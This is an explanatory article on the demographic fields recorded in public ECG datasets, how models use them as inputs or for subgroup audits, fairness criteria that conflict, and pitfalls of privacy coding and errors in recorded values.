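# Demographic and sensitive-attribute fields in medical ECG datasets, and the fairness risks of using them as model inputs

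## What are demographic fields in an ECG dataset, and how can a model use them?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Hospitals perform many of these cheap, painless tests, and researchers have gathered some of the results into public datasets that anyone can use to train a model to detect heart disease. Each recording comes with a few facts about the patient, stored in columns called demographic fields. These nearly always include age and sex, sometimes race and ethnicity, and hardly ever education or income.

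Researchers need demographic fields to check whether a model works as well for women as for men. Developers can also give the model these fields as additional inputs to help it make a diagnosis. This second use is contested because sex, race and ethnicity are sensitive attributes, meaning that treating people unequally because of them would be unfair or unlawful.

### What a record contains

For a standard ECG, a nurse or technician attaches ten electrodes, four to the limbs and six to the chest. The machine usually records for ten seconds and combines the electrodes' signals into twelve leads, which show the same heartbeat from different angles. Each beat produces a small P wave as the heart's upper chambers activate, then a tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and then a broader T wave as the ventricles recover. Cardiologists read the heights and shapes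 of these waves and the time between them.

A dataset stores all this as numbers and text. The record of an invented patient, number 0417, might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content for patient 0417 |
|---|---|
| Waveform | 12 leads of 5,000 voltages each (500 per second for ten seconds) |
| Header | names of the leads, sampling rate, units |
| Metadata table | age 61, sex female, race Black, recording date, device |
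| Diagnostic label | structural heart disease: present |

Structural heart disease means disease of the heart's muscle, valves or chambers, which doctors normally confirm by ultrasound (echocardiography).

Datasets differ in where they store demographic fields. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate table of 28 columns, with patient details entered by nurses. In the competition files that Reyna, Sadr and colleagues (2022) published for *Will Two Do?*, age and sex are in the header, directly below the lead descriptions, so a program that opens the header to read the waveform also has access to both.

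To protect the privacy of very old patients, Wagner and colleagues set the age of everyone aged 90 or over in PTB-XL to 300, so a developer who doesn't check that column will train a model on false ages. The diagnostic labels also need care because they record opinions. About 67% of the initial PTB-XL reports came from a cardiologist and 31% from the ECG machine's software, and a second cardiologist later reviewed many of them. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group than in another that has it equally often, the dataset has label bias, and a model trained on it will tend to underdiagnose the same group.

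### How a network learns from records

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network the 60,000 voltages of patient 0417, and the network returns the predicted risk of structural heart disease as a number between 0 and 1. The program compares this number with the label and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would bring the two closer. It repeats this many times for every record.

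Older ECG software measured a fixed list of features and applied rules written by experts. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) explains that deep networks extract patterns from the raw signal without such a list. Nobody chooses these patterns, so a network can learn any that lower its error, including ones related more to the patient's age or sex than to the disease.

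Developers set some records aside to test whether the result holds for new patients. Wagner and colleagues divided PTB-XL into ten parts with similar mixes of diagnoses, ages and sexes, kept each patient's ECGs in the same part, and reserved the tenth part for the final test.

### One field, three roles

A model can take a demographic field, such as the patient's sex, as an input alongside the ECG voltages. Sex is normally encoded as 0 or 1, and its value can change the predicted risk. The example programs that Reyna and colleagues gave to competitors predict the diagnosis from age, sex and a measure of the signal strength in the leads.

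When researchers use a demographic field such as sex as an audit variable, the model predicts from the ECG voltages alone. The researchers then group the predictions by sex and compare the errors for women with those for men. Measuring performance separately for each group is called subgroup evaluation.

The entry can also replace the diagnosis as the target. The network then receives the voltages and returns a probability that the patient is female, and training pushes that probability towards 1 for patient 0417. Wagner and colleagues list inferring age and sex among the tasks researchers can use PTB-XL for.

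Changing "female" to "male" in a record and rerunning the model on the same waveform may change the predicted risk if sex is an input, but not if it is only an audit variable. Even when sex is only an audit variable, the waveform may contain patterns that reveal the patient's sex, and the network may rely on them. Such a pattern is called a proxy, and deleting the sex column does not remove it. An input must be available wherever the model runs, while an audit variable is needed only in the test data.

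### What the fields mean

Sex refers to biological characteristics such as chromosomes, reproductive anatomy and hormone levels. Gender refers to a person's identity and social role as a woman, a man or neither. An ECG dataset typically has a single column with two possible values. For example, *CODE-15%*, a Brazilian dataset of 345,779 recordings, has a column called "is_male" that is either true or false. This causes no trouble for most patients, but if a transgender patient is on hormone treatment, a user of the dataset can't tell whether the entry reflects chromosomes, current hormone levels or an identity document, which may not be equally relevant to the heart.

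Race and ethnicity are social categories that patients report themselves or staff assign to them. The US National Academies report *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) traces race to a belief in innate differences between socially created groups, and describes ethnicity as a more recent term for people with a similar national or regional background and shared cultural experience. Ancestry is a person's line of descent, and genetic ancestry is the part of that descent that geneticists can estimate from DNA.

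These concepts overlap but are not the same. Human genetic variation is continuous, and a single racial category includes people of very diverse descent. The committee gives the example of sickle cell disease, which American medicine has often treated as a "Black" disease. The sickle cell trait protects against malaria and follows the distribution of malaria, so the disease also occurs in people from Greece, India and Turkey. In *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), an earlier National Academies committee advised researchers never to assign genetic ancestry labels to people based on their race. The 2025 committee acknowledged, however, that some scientists and physicians regard race as an imperfect but sometimes useful stand-in for geographic ancestry. A race column in an ECG dataset may therefore carry information about descent, income, discrimination,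 environment or several of these together, and nothing in the data separates them.

### Physiological links

Age and sex have accepted links to the ECG. The best known concerns the QT interval, the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, which doctors correct for heart rate. *Electrocardiographic Findings in Brazilian Adults without Heart Disease* (Pinto Filho, Brant and colleagues, 2017) reports measurements from nearly 12,000 people. The median corrected interval was 410 milliseconds in men and 421 in women, and it rose with age in both sexes. Hormones could explain the sex difference. *A Review of Racial Differences and Disparities in ECG* (Zheng, Ani and colleagues, 2025) links oestrogen to a longer QT interval and notes that testosterone may shorten it. The sex difference is a poor guide to any individual's interval because the ranges overlap widely. The middle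 96% of men ranged from 379 to 451 milliseconds and the middle 96% of women from 389 to 459.

Researchers disagree about whether race affects the ECG. In the Brazilian study, the median corrected QT interval was 411 milliseconds in white men, 410 in brown men and 409 in black men (the categories follow the Brazilian census). Other intervals differed by a few milliseconds at most, and Pinto Filho and colleagues concluded that self-reported race had no significant influence. Zheng and colleagues reviewed studies from several countries and call for separate normal ranges by race. They report that African Americans have higher QRS voltages than white patients, and that healthy Black adults more often show inverted T waves and early repolarisation, a harmless pattern that doctors can mistake for a heart attack.

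The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the Brazilian team measured durations and electrical axes, while many of the differences in the review are in the height and shape of the waves. The main dispute is about causes. Zheng and colleagues name gene variants as a likely cause, but also high blood pressure, diabetes, diet and chronic stress, all of which vary between racial groups partly for social reasons. In the Brazilian sample, 43% of black women had high blood pressure, compared with 24% of white women. Any of these causes could explain a statistical association between race and the ECG.

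### Measures of performance

Suppose a model takes only the waveform as input and gives each of 400 invented patients one of four predicted risks of structural heart disease. Sex is an audit variable.

| Predicted risk | Men | Men with the disease | Women | Women with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 5% | 120 | 6 | 160 | 8 |
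| All | 200 | 40 | 200 | 25 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of disease. Here it is perfect for both sexes. For example, of the 20 women with a predicted risk of 60%, 12 (60%) have the disease, and the predicted and observed rates also match in the other rows.

To act on a predicted risk, a clinic must choose a decision threshold, the risk above which it flags a patient for an ultrasound. With a threshold of 50%, it flags the 20 women in the top row. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, here 12 of 25 women, or 48%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 167 of 175 women, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 12 of 20 women, or 60%. For men, sensitivity is 60%, specificity is 90% and positive predictive value is 60%.

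Lowering the threshold finds more disease but also sends more healthy people for tests, so the right level depends on how many missed cases a clinic can accept and how many tests it can run. PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025), a competition on a parasitic infection that damages the heart, based its cut-off on laboratory capacity. Blood tests were available for roughly 5% of patients, so the score was the share of all infected patients who were among the 5% with the highest predicted risk.

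AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. In the table, AUROC is 0.83 for men and 0.79 for women. Wagner and colleagues recommend it for comparing models on PTB-XL, and it suits that purpose, but it does not measure calibration. If a software fault halved every predicted risk, the AUROC would not change because the ranking would be the same, but a clinic using a 50% threshold would flag nobody.

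Predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, depends heavily on how common the disease is. Shaulian and colleagues cite a 2019 network that detects a weakly pumping heart with a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 have the condition, such a network would flag about 17 of the 20 and about 140 of the 980 without it, so its predictive value would be 11%. If 200 of the 1,000 had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of 60%.

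### Three fairness criteria that can conflict

Demographic parity, or equal flagging rates, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. It matters most where a flag gives access to something scarce, such as a specialist appointment. Equal opportunity, or equal sensitivity, requires the model to detect the same share of diseased patients in each group. Predictive parity, or equal predictive value, requires flagged patients to be equally likely to have the disease, whatever their group.

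With a single threshold of 50%, the invented model meets only the criterion of equal predictive value. A clinic could keep that threshold for men and try lower ones for women:

| Group and threshold | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 50% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Women, 50% | 10% | 48% | 60% |
| Women, 25% | 15% | 60% | 50% |
| Women, 15% | 20% | 68% | 42.5% |

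Each threshold for women makes one measure equal between women and men but leaves the other two unequal. A threshold of 25% gives women with the disease the same chance of detection as men with the disease, but more healthy women get ultrasounds. A threshold of 15% flags the same share of women and men but widens the gap in predictive value.

No cleverer choice of thresholds would satisfy all three criteria, for a reason that takes one line of arithmetic. In any group,

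share flagged × positive predictive value = disease rate × sensitivity,

because both sides give the share of the group that is flagged and diseased. For men this is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.20 × 0.60, and for women at the 50% threshold it is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.125 × 0.48. If flagging rate, predictive value and sensitivity were all the same for both sexes, the disease rates would have to be the same too, unless the model detected no disease at all. Two criteria can hold together. A perfect model has a sensitivity and a predictive value of 100% in both sexes, and it flags 20% of the men and 12.5% of the women.

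The lower thresholds for women also make the sex field an input to the decision. The network still receives only the waveform, but the clinic now needs to know each patient's sex to decide whom to flag.

These calculations assume the recorded diagnoses are correct. If doctors had missed the disease in 15 of the 200 women, the real disease rate would be 20% in both sexes, and the conflict between the criteria would result from the missed diagnoses.

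## Which attributes do public ECG datasets record?

Nine well-known public ECG datasets cover patient characteristics unevenly. PTB-XL comes from Germany and CODE-15% from a Brazilian telehealth network. MIMIC-IV-ECG comes from a hospital in Boston, Harvard-Emory from hospitals in Boston and Atlanta, and EchoNext from Columbia University's medical centre in New York. The Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo collection and the 2018 China Physiological Signal Challenge (CPSC) set both come from China. PhysioNet, a US archive of medical recordings, released the Georgia set as part of the data for its 2020 and 2021 competitions. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database is the oldest, with recordings from the 1970s.

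The table shows what each release itself contains. Anyone can download open datasets. Restricted datasets require users to register and sign a data use agreement, and credentialed datasets also require the platform to check their identity. Sizes for the Chinese, Georgia and MIT-BIH data come from ECGBench, a catalogue of 64 public ECG datasets.

| Dataset | Country | ECGs (patients) | Access | Age and sex | Race and ethnicity | Education | Height and weight |
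|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | Germany | 21,799 (18,869) | Open | Yes | No | No | Yes, with gaps |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | US | about 800,000 (about 160,000) | Open | No | No | No | No |
| Harvard-Emory | US | 11,607,261 (2,167,795) | Credentialed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| EchoNext | US | 100,000 (not stated) | Restricted | Yes | Yes, in one column | No | No |
| CODE-15% | Brazil | 345,779 (233,770) | Open | Yes | No | No | No |
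| Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo | China | 45,152 (45,152) | Open | Yes | No | No | No |
| Georgia | US | part of a collection of 88,253 | Open | Yes | No | No | No |
| CPSC 2018 | China | 6,877 (about 6,877) | Open | Yes | No | No | No |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | US | 48 (47) | Open | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the seven open datasets contains race or ethnicity. Harvard-Emory and EchoNext do, and both require a signed agreement.

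The table includes four of the six most used databases (CPSC 2018, MIT-BIH, PTB-XL and Chapman-Shaoxing), and none of the four has a race field either. *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia* (2026), a systematic review of deep learning for rhythm disorders and poor blood supply to the heart, counted 163 uses of 52 databases. The top six accounted for 58% of those uses.

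### Missing at the clinic, or removed before release

PTB-XL has columns for age, sex, height and weight, but none for race, ethnicity or education. Its ECGs date from October 1989 to June 1996, and the description by Wagner and colleagues doesn't suggest that the clinics recorded race, so a later version is unlikely to add it. The dataset is 52% male, and the median age is 62.

Height and weight are useful because body size affects the voltages that reach the electrodes. Researchers can use them to check whether an apparent difference between women and men is partly a difference in size. However, some records lack these values. Staff entered them more often in the early years of the collection, so an analysis limited to patients with complete records will over-represent the oldest recordings.

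Wagner and colleagues also noticed some implausible heights, so they deleted the height of every patient whose body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) was above 40. This removes typing errors, but it can also remove correct values. For example, a severely obese person who is 1.65 metres tall and weighs 115 kilograms has an index of 42. Severely obese patients are therefore more likely than others to have no height in PTB-XL.

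Papers may report slightly different sizes for PTB-XL. The first release had 21,837 ECGs from 18,885 patients. Wagner and colleagues later removed 38 duplicate recordings in two steps, which left 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients in version 1.0.3. PhysioNet's competition files also include PTB-XL, with headers that keep age and sex but not height and weight.

*MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes ECGs recorded at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2019. The ECG machines held each patient's demographic details and medical record number, but before release the team stripped each file header down to the signal information, a substitute patient number and a shifted date. The separate table of machine measurements has columns for wave timings, electrical axes and the machine's text report, but not for age, sex or race.

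A researcher who wants these fields has to look up the patient number in the MIMIC-IV Clinical Database, which holds records of hospital and emergency visits. Gow and colleagues demonstrate the link with patient 10023771, who has three ECGs, only one of which falls within a hospital stay. Across the dataset, about 55% of ECGs overlap with a hospital admission and 25% with an emergency visit.

Sex is the easiest field to join, since one entry per patient serves all three ECGs. To calculate age, the researcher takes the patient's age in one reference year from the clinical database and adds or subtracts the years between that year and the ECG, which works because the date shift preserves the time between a patient's dates. Race comes from hospital visit records, so for the 2110 ECG the researcher would have to use an entry that staff made three years later.

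*ECG-LabWAS* (2026), a study of links between ECGs and laboratory results, included 115,921 MIMIC-IV patients. Their clinical records listed a sex for every patient, and 51% were female. In the combined race and ethnicity categories, 65.4% were White, 13.7% Black, 5.3% Hispanic or Latino, 3.5% Asian and 4.3% other. Race and ethnicity were unknown or missing for the remaining 7.8%.

Anyone can train a model on the MIMIC-IV-ECG waveforms, but patients' sex is recorded in the MIMIC-IV clinical database, which requires credentials. Only credentialed researchers can therefore check whether the model works as well for women as for men. PhysioNet opened the waveform files to everyone because version 1.0 no longer included the free text of cardiologists' reports, although ECGBench still lists the files as credentialed.

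### Datasets with race and ethnicity

Koscova and colleagues (2026) describe the Harvard-Emory ECG Database, by far the largest in the table. Massachusetts General Hospital and Emory University Hospital recorded its ECGs during routine care between 1980 and 2022. Its demographic fields are age, sex, race, ethnicity and education. Only education directly describes part of a patient's social position. It could help a researcher roughly judge whether a difference between racial groups has a social cause, but two people with the same schooling can differ greatly in income, housing and access to a doctor.

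Massachusetts General supplied 10,608,417 of the ECGs (91%) and 1,818,247 of the patients (84%), and Emory supplied the rest, so an average over the whole database mostly describes people treated in Boston. The published count for Emory was 1,452,964 recordings before the journal article and 998,844 in it. Adding the older figure to the Boston total gives about 12.1 million ECGs instead of 11.6 million.

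The entry for the Brain Data Science Platform's *Harvard-Emory ECG Database* specifies a restricted health data licence with a user agreement, so not everyone can download the database, although Koscova and colleagues call it open-access.

The fields in *EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026) changed after its first release. The dataset contains 100,000 ECGs with diagnoses of structural heart disease from ultrasound. All patients were adults who had both tests within a year of each other between 2008 and 2022. The first version included age and sex but not race. Version 1.1.0, released on 15 September 2025, added three columns: the setting in which staff took the ECG, a marker for each patient's most recent ECG, and a combined "race_ethnicity" field. Version 1.1.1, released in April 2026, only updated the citation.

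The new field has six values: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian, other and unknown. A patient can have only one, so the field cannot record someone as both Black and Hispanic. Elias and Finer report a high proportion of Hispanic and Black patients but only 3.4% Asian patients.

Before version 1.1.0, outside researchers could not use the public data to compare a model's errors between racial groups, though the developers could do so with the hospital's records. Outsiders therefore could not use the first release to check Elias and Finer's statement that the full EchoNext model, trained on more than a million records, performed consistently across racial and ethnic groups. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a study of whether language models act on the beliefs they express, has since used the new race column as one of four patient characteristics in a task about heart disease.

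EchoNext's training set can include several ECGs from one person, so a group's share of the ECGs can differ from its share of the patients. If a dataset were made up of equal numbers of Black and white patients, but Black patients had three ECGs each on average and white patients had one, 75% of the ECGs would come from Black patients. Counting only the ECGs marked as most recent gives each group's share of patients. For validation and testing, Elias and Finer keep only the latest ECG per patient.

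EchoNext also includes a file of model-ready numbers. Its seven columns, which the developers feed to their own model, include age and sex but not race. Elias and Finer replaced most missing values in this file with the median. A patient of unknown age would therefore appear to be of median age, and users have to check the metadata table to find out which ages are missing.

Race, along with sex and ethnicity, was also missing from earlier open releases of TMED-2, a set of heart-ultrasound scans from Tufts Medical Center in Boston. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports that researchers obtained these fields, with ethics approval, for 599 labelled scans and resolved a vague "Other" category by reading the hospital records more carefully.

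Some private ECG collections also include race. *Electrocardiographic sex index* used 3,573,844 ECGs from Wake Forest University School of Medicine in North Carolina, where 75% of the 754,761 patients were White and 17% were Black. In the United States, at least, public ECG datasets seem to rarely include race more because hospitals don't release it than because they don't record it.

### Datasets with only age and sex

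*CODE-15%* contains 15% of the patients in a larger collection from Minas Gerais, a Brazilian state where the telehealth network serves 811 of 853 municipalities. It has no race column, although Brazilian researchers do study race and the ECG, as Pinto Filho and colleagues did for the QT interval. It has two age columns, one for the patient's real age and one for the age that a neural network predicted from the ECG. A developer who uses every numerical column as an input would therefore also be giving the model another network's prediction.

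The newer CODE-II dataset comes from the same network. *CODE-II* (2025) describes its public part as 15,000 ECGs from as many patients, plus the waveforms of a test set. The full dataset is restricted. The paper reports that the test set covers 8,475 adults, 57.5% of them female, with a mean age of 55.5. Staff recorded other illnesses by ticking a box for each one present, so an empty box may mean that the patient did not have the illness or that nobody asked.

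The Chinese data come in overlapping versions that are easy to confuse. The original Chapman-Shaoxing set has 10,646 patients, with 5,956 men and 4,690 women according to *Developing Graph Convolutional Networks and Mutual Information for Arrhythmic Diagnosis*. The later version adds patients from Ningbo First Hospital and has 45,152 ECGs, one per patient according to ECGBench. *Electrocardiographic sex index* attributes the same 45,152 ECGs to 10,646 patients, which seems to combine the new number of ECGs with the old number of patients. This mistake could affect how researchers split the data, because it implies that each patient has about four ECGs.

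*Electrocardiographic sex index* also describes all the patients as Asian. The dataset has no field for race, so this can only be an inference from the hospitals' location. The label is probably right for nearly everyone, but researchers can't use it to compare racial groups, and it doesn't distinguish between ethnic groups within China.

*RT-AFNet* notes that CPSC 2018 pools ECGs from 11 Chinese hospitals. In PhysioNet's competition version, the headers of both CPSC 2018 and the Georgia set have fields for age and sex. The Georgia ECGs come from Emory University, which also contributed to Harvard-Emory. Emory probably had race on record for many of these patients, but the competition's header format had no field for it.

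The MIT-BIH database consists of half-hour recordings from 22 women and 25 men aged 23 to 89, according to *Explainable hybrid deep learning framework with Grad-CAM for heartbeat-level arrhythmia classification*. Researchers still use it heavily to study heartbeats, but it was not designed as a sample of the population.

Datasets encode sex differently, which can cause errors when developers merge them. PTB-XL encodes men as 0 and women as 1, while EchoNext's file for models encodes women as 0 and men as 1. CODE-15% has a column that is true for men. If a developer joins the PTB-XL and EchoNext columns without recoding one of them, PTB-XL's German women and EchoNext's American men will share a code, and any comparison of the model's errors by sex will be meaningless.

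### Is veteran status available?

None of the nine datasets documents a field for veteran status. The published column lists of PTB-XL, EchoNext and CODE-15% do not include one, and the MIMIC-IV-ECG files contain no personal characteristics.

For Harvard-Emory, Koscova and colleagues list age, sex, race, ethnicity and education, but not military service. Their summary is weaker evidence than a full data dictionary, and the Brain Data Science Platform adds new data as they become available. A developer with access should check the column names in the current release before concluding that there is no military service field, and should not assume that there is one because some other American hospital database has it.

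Almost every patient in datasets from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals is a veteran, so veteran status describes each dataset as a whole. A column with the same value, "veteran", for every patient would not help a network distinguish patients with a disease from patients without it.

VA data can still show how well a model works among veterans, but not whether it works less well for them than for other people. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 at a VA hospital and 0.85 at a university hospital. The gap might be related to military service, but the hospitals may also differ in their ECG machines, how readily their doctors order an ultrasound, and how ill their patients are. VA patients are also mostly men. To isolate veteran status, researchers would need data on veterans and non-veterans from the same hospitals, with a field that identifies the veterans.

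### How common each field is

*Demographic reporting in biosignal datasets* (Jiang, Ashar and colleagues, 2024) covers every open dataset on PhysioNet as of July 2023. Of the 181 datasets, 175 involved people, and these included ECGs, brain recordings and movement data.

| Information reported | Datasets | Share of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 142 | 81.1% |
| Age | 139 | 79.4% |
| Race | 23 | 13.1% |
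| Ethnicity | 14 | 8.0% |
| All four | 12 | 6.9% |
| None | 25 | 14.3% |

These percentages probably overstate what a developer can use. When PhysioNet's page gave no information, Jiang and colleagues checked the original publication, which may report only an average age or the percentage of women. The audit counts such a dataset as reporting age or sex even if its files don't give each patient's age or sex, which a researcher needs for subgroup evaluation.

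Terminology was also inconsistent. Two datasets labeled ethnicity as race, and five labeled race as ethnicity. Smaller datasets often took their recordings from larger ones and could report only the attributes those included, so leaving race out of one large dataset can mean it is missing from many later ones.

The 54 datasets in the audit's cardiac group had on average 24% more male than female participants. Participants' average age was 50.6 years, based on the 34 datasets that gave enough information. The sex imbalance was larger than in critical care (7%) or human movement (2%), although the differences between fields were not statistically significant. The 24% average counts every dataset equally, regardless of size, so it may differ from the imbalance across all participants combined.

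Geography explains some of the missing race data. Datasets from only five of 31 countries reported race: the United States, the Netherlands, Spain, Brazil and Russia. No dataset came from Africa. Jiang and colleagues suggest that researchers in places with fewer racial minorities may see less reason to record race, and warn that omitting it could hide poor performance in small groups. But even in the United States, where hospitals have long collected race, only 17 of 89 datasets (19%) reported it.

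A review of 72 heart-failure datasets found that 29% recorded race or ethnicity, compared with at most about 14% of the 175 datasets in the PhysioNet audit. The audit found race in 23 datasets and ethnicity in 14. At least 12 datasets had both, so at most 25 had either one.

The audit predates the public releases of MIMIC-IV-ECG and EchoNext, and it does not cover databases on other platforms, such as Harvard-Emory. Since the audit, the amount of ECG data that includes race has grown enormously, mainly because of one database, but the number of datasets that include race has grown much less.

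Jiang and colleagues propose that archives give each dataset a completeness score from 0 to 4, with one point each for age, sex or gender, race, and ethnicity. Harvard-Emory would score 4, PTB-XL and CODE-15% would score 2, and MIMIC-IV-ECG would score 0 without its linked records. EchoNext's score would depend on whether its combined race and ethnicity column earns one point or two. They also want archives to ask for income and education, which would not affect the score.

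### How privacy rules change the fields

Publishers alter some demographic fields to make health records anonymous. Those who follow the "Safe Harbor" method in the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) remove names, record numbers and exact dates, and put everyone aged 90 or over into a single group. Few people live that long, so an exact age, together with a hospital and a diagnosis, might identify someone.

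The rule does not say how to store that group, and publishers have chosen different ways. PTB-XL uses an age of 300, while EchoNext uses 90. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026) describes a third approach in MC-MED, a dataset of emergency patients, which shifts each age by up to two years and sets 90 as the maximum. The same three people would look like this:

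| True age | In EchoNext | In PTB-XL | In MC-MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 64 | 62 to 66 |
| 89 | 89 | 89 | 87 to 90 |
| 93 | 90 | 300 | 90 |

EchoNext's method of recording patients over 90 as 90 is the easiest to overlook, because 90 is a believable age. It does little harm in most analyses, but a researcher cannot tell a patient of 90 from one of 99, and the average age of the oldest group will be too low. Wagner and colleagues describe PTB-XL's patients as ranging from 0 to 95 years old, but the released age column does not show which patient was 95.

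An age of 300 is easier to spot but does more damage if developers miss it. If 98 patients have an average age of 62 and two more have an age of 300, the average for all 100 rises to almost 67. Many developers also rescale age before training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A few values of 300 inflate the standard deviation, so the rescaled ages of a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old end up closer together.

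Deleting every record with an age over 120, as a routine check for typing errors, would remove exactly the patients aged 90 and over, whose ages are recorded as 300. This can introduce bias, because more women than men live that long and the deleted records would probably include more women. It is safer to keep these patients in a group labelled "90 or over" and, if the model needs a number, to replace 300 with 90.

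MC-MED randomly shifts patients' ages by up to two years, so any division by age will put some patients in the wrong group. For example, a patient of 64 may appear as 66 and be counted among those over 65. The effect is small for broad groups, because only patients within two years of a boundary can cross it.

Publishers also treat dates differently. PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG shift each patient's dates by a random amount, which hides the real year but preserves the time between that patient's ECGs. EchoNext keeps only the real year, so researchers can check whether a model's errors changed between 2008 and 2022, for instance because the hospital's patients changed.

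Safe Harbor does not require publishers to remove sex, race, ethnicity or education, so it doesn't explain why so many datasets lack them. Privacy is still a reasonable concern when several fields appear together. Jiang and colleagues recommend publishing these characteristics for each participant but warn that too much detail could identify people. The risk depends on the size of the dataset. Age and sex alone single out some of the 47 people in MIT-BIH, and adding race and education would single out more. Most combinations would fit many of the 2.2 million people in Harvard-Emory, but a rare one could still identify a single patient.

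## How far do these fields allow a model to be checked by group?

If the test data have a race column, a researcher can easily calculate a model's sensitivity for Black patients. The reliability of the result depends on whether the race entries are correct, how many Black patients with the disease are in the data, and which patients doctors tested for it.

### How values enter the record

Some patients state their own race and ethnicity when they register at a hospital or enrol in a study. For others, a clerk or nurse may fill in the field without asking, going by appearance, surname or an old record. Age and sex can also be typed into the ECG machine by the technician, who may mistype an age or leave a field blank when in a hurry. The finished dataset seldom shows how each value was obtained.

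Conflicting entries for the same patient are one of the few visible signs of error. In MIMIC-IV, a patient's recorded race can differ between hospital visits. *ECG-LabWAS* gave each patient the most frequent known category across all hospital and emergency visits. Under this rule, a patient with the entries "White", "White" and "Hispanic" counts as White, and one with "Unknown", "Unknown" and "Black" counts as Black. The rule is sensible, but it hides the disagreement from later users and can't correct an error for a patient with only one visit.

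The same study used a different rule for the emergency patients in MC-MED, where Hispanic ethnicity took precedence over race. A Black Hispanic patient therefore always counts as Hispanic in the MC-MED results, while in the MIMIC-IV results the patient's group depends on which label staff chose most often.

Even a low rate of errors in recorded race can distort results for a small group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 white and 200 Black patients with a disease, and a model detects 80% of the white patients and 60% of the Black patients. If staff recorded 5% of each group as the other, the "Black" group would contain 190 Black and 50 white patients, and its measured sensitivity would be 64%. The "white" group would hardly change, at just under 80%. The measured gap would be about 16 percentage points instead of 20.

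"Unknown" can mean that the patient declined to answer, was too ill to answer, or was never asked. Researchers often drop these patients from comparisons, which can remove the patients for whom a model works worst. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, trained a model on EchoNext to detect a weakly pumping heart. They defined this as an ejection fraction (the share of the left ventricle's blood pumped out with each beat) of 45% or less. They tested the model on held-out EchoNext patients and patients from MIMIC-IV.

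| Test data | Patients | Share with a weak heart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext, all | 5,442 | 17.7% | 0.88 |
| EchoNext, race unknown | 768 | 22.3% | 0.86 |
| MIMIC-IV, all | 16,017 | 15.7% | 0.87 |
| MIMIC-IV, race unknown | 908 | 18.8% | 0.81 |

In both hospitals, patients of unknown race had the highest rate of disease and the lowest AUROC of any racial group. The difference in AUROC is clearer in MIMIC-IV, where the 95% confidence interval for the unknown group (0.78 to 0.85) lies below that for all patients (0.86 to 0.88). One possible explanation is that the sickest patients arrive unable to answer questions and also have ECGs that are harder to interpret.

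### What a two-valued sex field hides

With only two values for sex, researchers can't calculate a model's error rates for transgender, non-binary or intersex patients, whose results are included in the averages for women and men. If a model detected a disease in 80% of most patients who had it, but in only 40% of those in a group that made up 1 in 200 of them, the overall sensitivity would be 79.8%, too close to 80% for anyone to notice the problem.

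A third sex or gender category doesn't help much if it is vague or tiny. *ECG-LabWAS* reports MC-MED's third category as "Other / Missing", which doesn't distinguish people with another sex or gender from people whose entry is blank. It contains 19 of 31,826 patients. Only one of the 19 was in the test set.

The sex field's two values also group together people whose hearts may differ for hormonal reasons. If oestrogen lengthens the QT interval, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, women before and after menopause may differ in a way the field doesn't record. Splitting women by age captures some of this difference but doesn't identify those on hormone treatment.

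### Researchers test the groups they have columns for

*Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that needs only a single-lead ECG, the kind a smartwatch can record. The researchers trained it on 37,389 pairs of ECGs and ultrasound reports and tested it on patients from hospitals in Beijing and Tianjin. Their subgroup results cover age and sex, but not race, ethnicity or any social characteristic.

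It is unclear which hospital even these results come from. According to the text, they come from the Beijing hospital, but according to the table's caption, they come from the external cohort, which would mean Tianjin. The recordings in the sex comparison add up to 3,181 and those in the age comparison to 2,172, so at least 1,000 recordings are in one comparison but not the other.

*Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) also tests fairness only by sex and age. But it divides age more finely than most papers, and reports a specificity of 78% in children under 10, compared with over 90% between the ages of 10 and 90.

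Studies that use American data usually report results for more groups because the datasets have more demographic fields. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests its model on EchoNext by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and the setting where the ECG was taken. None of these studies compared groups by education or income. A paper that reports equal performance "across demographic groups" may therefore have compared patients only by sex and age.

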